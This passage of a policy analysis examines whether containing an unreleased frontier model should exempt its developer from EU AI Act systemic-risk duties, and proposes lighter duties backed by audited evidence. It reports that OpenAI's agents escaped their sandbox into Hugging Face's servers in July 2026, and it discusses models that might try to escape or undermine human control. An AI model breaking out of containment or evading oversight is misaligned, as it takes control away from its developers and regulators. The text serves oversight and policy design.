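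If the Commission wanted to give more weight to release plans, amending the thresholds would be more suitable than deciding individual rebuttals. It can amend them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers in the Act, and Recital 111 allows thresholds to take account of how a provider will market a model. An amended threshold would apply equally to every developer, and the Commission could define "internal" and "partner" instead of leaving each company to supply its own definitions in a rebuttal. However, the recital still calls for thresholds that strongly predict capability and risk, so a new threshold based mainly on release plans would be hard to defend.

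### How acceptance would undermine itself

Suppose the Commission accepts containment as a ground for rebutting the presumption. A company shows that its weights are on isolated machines, that 12 people can use them and that guards watch the building. The Commission agrees that the model presents no systemic risk and removes it from the class. Because its security was good, the company no longer has the duty under Article 55 to protect the model and the machines that hold it.

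Containment lasts only as long as staff maintain it. They have to replace old equipment, review who has access, and resist colleagues' requests to connect the model to something useful. A rebuttal based on low capability needs no such upkeep, because making a weak model much stronger takes more training, which the owner would know about.

The company would have its own reasons to protect an expensive model, but they might not be strong enough. Suppose good security costs €30 million a year and prevents expected losses of €15 million to the company and €60 million to everyone else. The security is worth having because it prevents €75 million of harm, but a company free of the duty would save a net €15 million a year by dropping it. A company with more valuable secrets might keep the security anyway, but the law imposes a duty because some companies would not.

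This objection is serious because it applies even if every statement in the rebuttal is true on the day of the decision. Accepting the rebuttal would remove one of the reasons to expect those statements to stay true.

### Conditional and reversible acceptance

The company can answer that acceptance needn't be permanent. Under paragraph 42, a provider must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, or if the provider learns that one will. The same applies if the original information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, wrong or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision, which returns the model to the class. It may also designate the model under Annex XIII.

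These provisions could give containment some legal force. The acceptance decision might record that the model has no network connection, that only 12 named people can use it, and that nobody outside the company receives its outputs. If the company planned to give 200 engineers access next month, it would have to tell the Commission now. The company couldn't quietly drop these restrictions and keep the exemption, because the decision would be based partly on them.

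So the company would not be completely free to do as it liked after acceptance. The reply works well for changes the company plans, such as a launch or a new group of users, but much less well for the failures that matter most.

OpenAI did not know in July 2026 that its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. A company in the same position couldn't notify the Commission of a change it hadn't noticed. If the Commission had exempted its model from the systemic-risk class, the company would also have no Article 55 duty to run the evaluations or track the serious incidents that might have revealed the change. By the time the Commission reversed its decision, the weights might have been copied to someone else's computer, and restoring the company's duty to protect the model would not recover them.

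The European Commission could send its own inspectors. Their evaluations could be intrusive, since the implementing regulation lets the Commission request access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that employees have. The Commission's new Whistleblower Tool also lets people working with a provider report possible violations securely, so an engineer could use it after seeing a supposedly isolated model go online. Both are useful, but inspectors see only what is happening on the day they visit, and whistleblowers have to know what the company promised.

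Staffing also limits how many contained models the EU could check. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's model evaluation unit has 36 people. If each works 220 days a year, the unit has 7,920 staff-days. If checking one model's containment took four people ten days and was repeated every month, each model would need 480 staff-days a year, so the whole unit could monitor 16 models and do no other work. The length of a check is a guess, and outside experts could do some of the work, but monthly checks would still miss a three-day break-in like July's.

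The Commission could set stricter conditions, such as continuous monitoring, regular outside tests of the isolation, immediate reports of any breach and a fixed standard of security. Together these would deal with much of the objection, but they would also recreate most of the duties from which the company had just been released. Their legal basis would be unclear too, because the guidelines describe an acceptance decision as requiring new notices and mention no continuing security duties. It would be simpler to leave the model in the systemic-risk class and adjust its developer's duties.

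Containment should therefore not rebut the presumption, even when there is good evidence that the model is contained. That evidence can show that the provider has already done much of what Article 55 requires, and it may justify fewer duties of other kinds. But it describes how well the provider is controlling a dangerous capability, and the provider should remain accountable for that control.

### Five models

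The table covers five models, all trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It shows whether each model is in scope, whether its provider could rebut the presumption, and what this policy judgement implies for it. The middle two columns are predictions, since neither the courts nor the Commission has publicly decided a similar case.

| Model | Does the Act cover it? | Would containment rebut the presumption? | Policy judgement |
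|---|---|---|---|
| Weights encrypted offline and never run | Probably not, if nobody plans to sell it | No | Few duties beyond security and notice |
| A public laboratory's isolated research model | Probably not, if science is its sole purpose | No | Security and tested isolation |
| An internal coding agent with broad permissions | Disputed | No, and it isn't contained | Full duties, except those that concern customers |
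| A teacher model | Depends on its link to the models on sale | No | Security, and checks on what it passes on |
| A model shared with forty partners | Yes, if the developer supplies it commercially in the EU | No, and outsiders have access | Full duties, including checks on partners |

The encrypted model is the company's best case, because nobody can misuse it, it can't act, and no research depends on it. But encryption protects the model only from people without the key, and the company holds the key. Anyone with both the key and a copy of the file would have all the abilities of the original, so encryption only appears to pass the copy test.

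This company would also struggle to prove that the model is weak. If nobody has run it since training, the only evidence is a forecast based on the training data and the loss. To get benchmark results, staff would have to decrypt and run the model, briefly giving up the isolation the company wants to rely on. A developer that is certain it will never need the model would do better to delete every copy.

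For the public laboratory, the model's purpose matters more than its isolation. If researchers built it solely for science, the exclusion in Article 2(6) should apply, and they have no presumption to rebut. The Commission showed some sympathy for such projects when it raised its indicative threshold for a "general-purpose" model to 10^23 FLOP. It had concluded that the smaller models among its examples were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover, because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. But those models used at least a hundred times less compute than this one. A model above 10^25 FLOP is just as useful to a thief if a university owns it, so legislators would have good reason to require security even where the present Act may not.

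The company can't truthfully describe the coding agent as contained, because the agent can read and change the company's code and perhaps use the internet. The company's argument therefore fails whether or not containment can legally rebut the presumption. The agent's permissions may also count against the company, since the Commission considers tool use when it assesses capability. If the company later sold a coding product built on the model, the model would also count as marketed under Recital 97, although Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission hasn't clarified the limits of this rule.

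An isolated teacher model can still influence millions of people through its students, the models it is used to train. Annex XIII wouldn't obviously count the students' users as the teacher's, so the teacher's measured reach could be zero even if its students are very widely used. The definition of systemic risk fits this case rather well, because errors or biases can spread from the teacher through its students to the firms that build on them.

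It is less clear whether the Act covers the teacher model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. If a student counts as the same model as its teacher under the lifecycle rule, the teacher was arguably on the market from the day the student went on sale. DLA Piper goes further and reads the guidelines as adding the original model's compute to a distilled version's total, although the Commission's own counting rules let developers leave it out. A provider that sells only the student would do well to ask the AI Office before assuming that the teacher is out of scope.

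Forty partners are 0.4% of the 10,000 business users that trigger the presumption about reach, and the developer could fairly cite this as restraint compared with a public launch. But the presumption based on compute doesn't depend on the number of users, and the partners are outsiders. Any of them could connect the model to a hospital's network or give a careless contractor access to it. The developer could promise to notify the Commission of every substantial change, but many of those changes would happen on computers it doesn't control, and it would learn of them only if a partner told it.

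## Lighter duties in exchange for proven containment

A developer whose model stays in the systemic-risk class can still ask for duties that fit how it uses the model. The company with the 3 × 10^25 model would accept that the law applies, show the regulator how it contains the model, and stop carrying out the duties that serve no purpose while outsiders have no access.

### Which duties lapse without a release

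| Duty | Effect of keeping the model internal |
|---|---|
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Pointless until such a firm exists |
| Checks on customers and filters for their requests | Pointless until there are customers |
| Protection of the weights | Unchanged |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Unchanged |
| Reports of serious incidents | Unchanged, though outsiders are less likely to notice an incident |
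| Notice to the regulator that the model exists | More pressing, because there is no launch to notice |
| Oversight of staff and of the model's own actions | More pressing, because internal copies can have wider permissions and fewer safeguards |

Lighter duties save a company less than it might expect. An unreleased model has no customers, so excusing the company from filtering their requests saves almost nothing. Any real saving has to come from changing how the company meets its remaining duties. For example, the regulator could accept confidential reports instead of public ones, or a short update when nothing has changed. The company would save the most on a model in storage and very little on a research agent with wide permissions.

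OpenAI's practice supports stricter oversight of internal work. The company gives three reasons for tight controls during research, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on its November safety document. Models at that stage have not finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Researchers sometimes run far more agents together than the public would, such as the 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at individually.

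Anthropic also considers internal use more dangerous than external use in at least one respect. A heading in its *Risk Report* (2026) describes catastrophic harm from external use as "unlikely compared with internal usage". The heading covers only misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) that the company knows about or that appears in particular contexts.

Even filters still have some use when a model stays internal, because employees can misuse it too. When OpenAI's staff start using a model for everyday work, the company gives it the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as its public products, according to 日本時事新聞.

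### Contained use and deliberate release

Other hazardous industries already have lighter rules for contained work. Stix and colleagues compared several of them and focused on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, because these most resemble AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

The EU has separate directives for genetically modified organisms inside and outside containment. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of modified micro-organisms, in which the user takes specific measures to limit their contact with people and the environment. Directive 2001/18/EC covers deliberate release, in which the user intentionally introduces modified organisms into the environment without such measures. A laboratory that keeps modified microbes in sealed vessels therefore still has legal duties, but they differ from those of a company that sells a modified crop.

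Under the contained-use directive, the user must assess how much harm the organisms could do and assign the work to one of four classes. The class determines how strong the containment must be and what the user must do before starting.

| Class | Risk | Before the work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority once, when first using the premises, then keep a record of each risk assessment |
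| 2 | Low | Notify the authority, and wait 45 days if the premises are new to this class of work |
| 3 | Moderate | Obtain written consent, which can take 45 days at approved premises and 90 days elsewhere |
| 4 | High | Obtain the same consent, with the strictest containment |

A user who is unsure which class applies must take the stricter measures unless enough evidence justifies weaker ones and the authority agrees. Users must report accidents immediately and review their containment regularly, and at once if it no longer seems adequate. If a failure could seriously endanger people outside, an emergency plan must exist before the work begins.

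The deliberate-release directive requires consent for field trials as well as for sales. A scientist who plants a modified crop in an open field has released it, even if the planting is purely for research. AI regulators could apply the same principle to developers that call their models "research-only", and ask how the developers contain those models rather than why they built them.

An AI version of the four classes would start from what a model could do if containment failed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been rewriting since August 2026, uses a simpler scale of this kind. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capabilities, and also during development for models that reach the "Critical" level, "irrespective of deployment plans".

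The analogy is weaker for recovery after an escape. Escaped microbes can multiply, much as a thief can copy a stolen model, but biologists can often work with weakened strains that survive poorly outside the laboratory. Developers have no reliable equivalent for model weights, which work just as well on a thief's computers.

A more important difference is that a model can try to escape. Legislators could list the physical measures for each class in a table because microbes don't look for a way out. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandbox in July 2026, so a regulator would have to require new tests of the barriers for each stronger model.

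Containment also limits a model's usefulness more often than a microbe's. Microbes can produce insulin inside a sealed tank, but a software agent needs access to the systems it works on. Once OpenAI moves a model from research to everyday internal use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. By the logic of the two directives, such use is closer to deliberate release than to contained use, even if only employees can give the model instructions.

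### Chemicals that never leave the plant

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, is a precedent for reducing paperwork when a substance is contained. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must normally register it, and must supply more safety data as the quantity rises. The requirements are lighter for intermediates, which are substances that a company makes only to turn into other substances. If the company confirms that it keeps an intermediate under strictly controlled conditions, it can generally register using only the data it already has.

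Under those conditions, technical equipment must rigorously contain the substance throughout its life, including during production, cleaning, maintenance, sampling and waste disposal, and only trained and authorised staff may handle it. If the company ships the intermediate to another site, it must confirm that the same conditions apply there or obtain that confirmation from the user. For shipped intermediates above 1,000 tonnes a year, the company must provide additional data however well it contains them.

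A teacher model such as Llama 4 Behemoth is AI's nearest equivalent to a chemical intermediate, because its developer uses it to make other models. But unlike an intermediate, which is used up in the reaction, a teacher model remains intact after training its student models, so staff could use it for other work or a thief could take it. Because a teacher can pass its errors on to its students, lighter registration would make sense only if the developer also checked the students.

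REACH also exempts substances from registration for five years while companies use them in research on products and processes. A company must notify the European Chemicals Agency and name any customers taking part. The agency can require, for instance, that only those customers' staff handle the substance and that it never reaches the public. It can extend the exemption by up to five years, or by up to ten for medicines and for substances that the company doesn't market.

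A similar exemption with an expiry date, named partners and enforceable conditions would suit experimental models, but five years would be far too long. At the current doubling time of about 3.6 months, models' time horizons would double more than 16 times in five years, compared with fewer than twice in six months. The longer extension for unmarketed substances would also be a poor precedent, because a company that keeps a model internal for ten years could lose or misuse it at any point in that time.

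### What could count as evidence

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* offers a starting point for the evidence, with questions about a model's capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. The questions apply to every model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. This includes models that the company also sells, so a launch doesn't end the reporting.

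The paper prioritises four disclosures because they would be useful without burdening companies much. A developer should explain which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond to them. It should say how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, and describe the internal models' safeguards. It should also report what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

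These answers would tell a regulator a lot about a company's general practice. A company that wants lighter duties for one model should have to make more specific statements, so that an inspector could find out if any of them were false. For the 3 × 10^25 model, they might look like this:

| What the company states | Possible evidence | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|
| The register lists every copy and variant | Storage and computing records | When someone makes a new copy or variant |
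| Only 30 named people can use them | Access list and login records | When the list grows |
| The model can use only the listed tools and networks | Permission settings, which an outsider tests | Before the company grants a new permission |
| Neither intruders nor the model can break the isolation | Attack tests by independent specialists | After six months, or when the model becomes more capable |
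| There have been no serious incidents | Incident log and confidential staff interviews | At the next quarterly report |

An inspector can check the register by sampling. Suppose 5% of the jobs on the company's computing cluster use a copy that isn't on the register. If an inspector picks 60 jobs at random and traces each to its weights, the chance of finding at least one unregistered copy is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

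If only 1% of the jobs use such a copy, the chance falls to 45%, and the inspector would need to check 299 jobs to reach 95%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing careless record-keeping but bad at finding one well-hidden copy. It also requires complete records, which the inspector could check against the number of chips and their electricity use.

The company could combine its evidence in a safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For containment, the main claim might be that nobody outside can use the model. The company would divide this into claims about employees, intruders and partners, and support each with test results and records.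 This structure makes gaps easier to see. If the company had tested its firewall against intruders but never checked its contractors, the claim about partners would have no evidence.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is difficult. But it already uses a simpler form of staged approval. Its November document requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient.

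Evidence also needs to stay current. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. It adopts a suggestion by Delaney and colleagues that each report's length depend on how much the risk has changed. If nothing important has changed, the company could mostly reaffirm its previous safety case. This shorter report is probably the best reward for stable containment, since it saves work without hiding the model from the regulator.

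It is hard to decide what counts as a significant change. Kwon and Casper point out that the EU's code of practice lets providers judge for themselves whether a change is material. A regulator granting lighter duties could instead agree with the company in advance on a list of triggers, such as any new connection to the internet, a set rise in benchmark scores or any breach of the isolation.

### Containment or limited ability

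Good evidence that a model is safe today may not be evidence that it is contained. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

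The review, by METR staff, was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It still draws a distinction that a regulator would need, between the chance that a model is both able and inclined to cause serious harm (a) and the chance that the company's safeguards fail to stop it (f). The overall risk is a × f.

In an invented example, one company has a weak model with a = 1% and f = 50%, so its risk is 0.5%. Another has a much stronger model with a = 20%, but its safeguards are much better, so f = 2.5% and the risk is also 0.5%. If each company then trains a successor with a = 40% and keeps its safeguards as they are, the risk rises to 20% at the first company and 1% at the second. In reality it would probably rise further at both, because a stronger model is also harder to contain.

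Lighter duties for containment should therefore depend on evidence that f is low. A company whose model is merely weak would be arguing from low capability instead, and should expect any relief to end when it trains a stronger model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that it is too early to build a system of audits. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

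The objection is stronger against some parts of a containment claim than others. An auditor can already check how many people have access to a model and which networks it can use. It is much harder to establish whether a highly capable model could break out of its isolation, and passing a test shows only that one set of attackers failed. A regulator could start relaxing duties based on access records while remaining cautious about claims that depend on predicting the model's behaviour.

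### Secrecy and cost

Developers have good reasons not to publish all this. A detailed account of safeguards could help an attacker, and a description of how a company uses its models could help a rival. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted assessors. The paper also predicts that companies will have little incentive to mislead, because their statements leave a written record. That may be too optimistic about companies whose models nobody else can examine, and a written record does not protect against honest mistakes.

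Recent arrangements show that outsiders can see confidential evidence without making it public. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, although it made no redactions. It could redact confidential information from METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic went further in an arrangement it announced on 15 October, which gives six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and gives Anthropic no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

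In November, OpenAI also began admitting assessors from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can choose its assessors and end their access. A regulator that granted lighter duties on the strength of these arrangements would need a say in who the assessors are and whether their access can be ended.

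Collecting evidence of containment may cost much less than containment itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* gives no cost estimate but predicts that most of the work will go into the first inventory of internal models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) puts the extra compute for safety monitoring during development at about 20%. Training the 3 × 10^25 model took about 16.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, the training run would cost about €34 million and the monitoring about €7 million more. Lighter duties shouldn't remove that expense, because the company's claim of containment depends on the monitoring.

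A company also has to report that a model exists before it can earn lighter duties by proving containment. Otherwise, regulators face the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe, in which they need information to oversee internal models but can get it only through oversight.

### Regulating developers instead of models

All this evidence concerns one model, but a developer may have dozens of variants that share the same staff, buildings and computing clusters. Some researchers would therefore assess the whole company. After the pilot review of four developers' internal models, METR's *June 2026 progress report* concluded that periodically assessing a company looks much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing a single model when it is publicly released.

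They might also make better use of a regulator's time. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about 140 staff-days, which is a rough guide to the effort needed, though it did not examine containment. If the EU's 36-person evaluation unit did nothing else, it could carry out four assessments of that size a year at each of 14 developers. The monthly containment checks imagined earlier would take up all of the unit's time with just 16 models, and two or three large developers might have that many between them.

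California already requires large developers to summarise the risks of their internal use of models every quarter. Companies' compliance documents often cover it in less detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally, and internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's equivalent document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

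A company-wide assessment can miss one badly guarded model if the company's practices are good on average. It would also be excessive for a university that holds a single large model in storage. A regulator could combine company-wide and model-level assessments by reviewing security, staff access and incident reporting once for the whole company, then examining the capabilities and permissions of its strongest models separately. A compute threshold for individual models can still identify which developers to assess, provided that it covers unreleased models.
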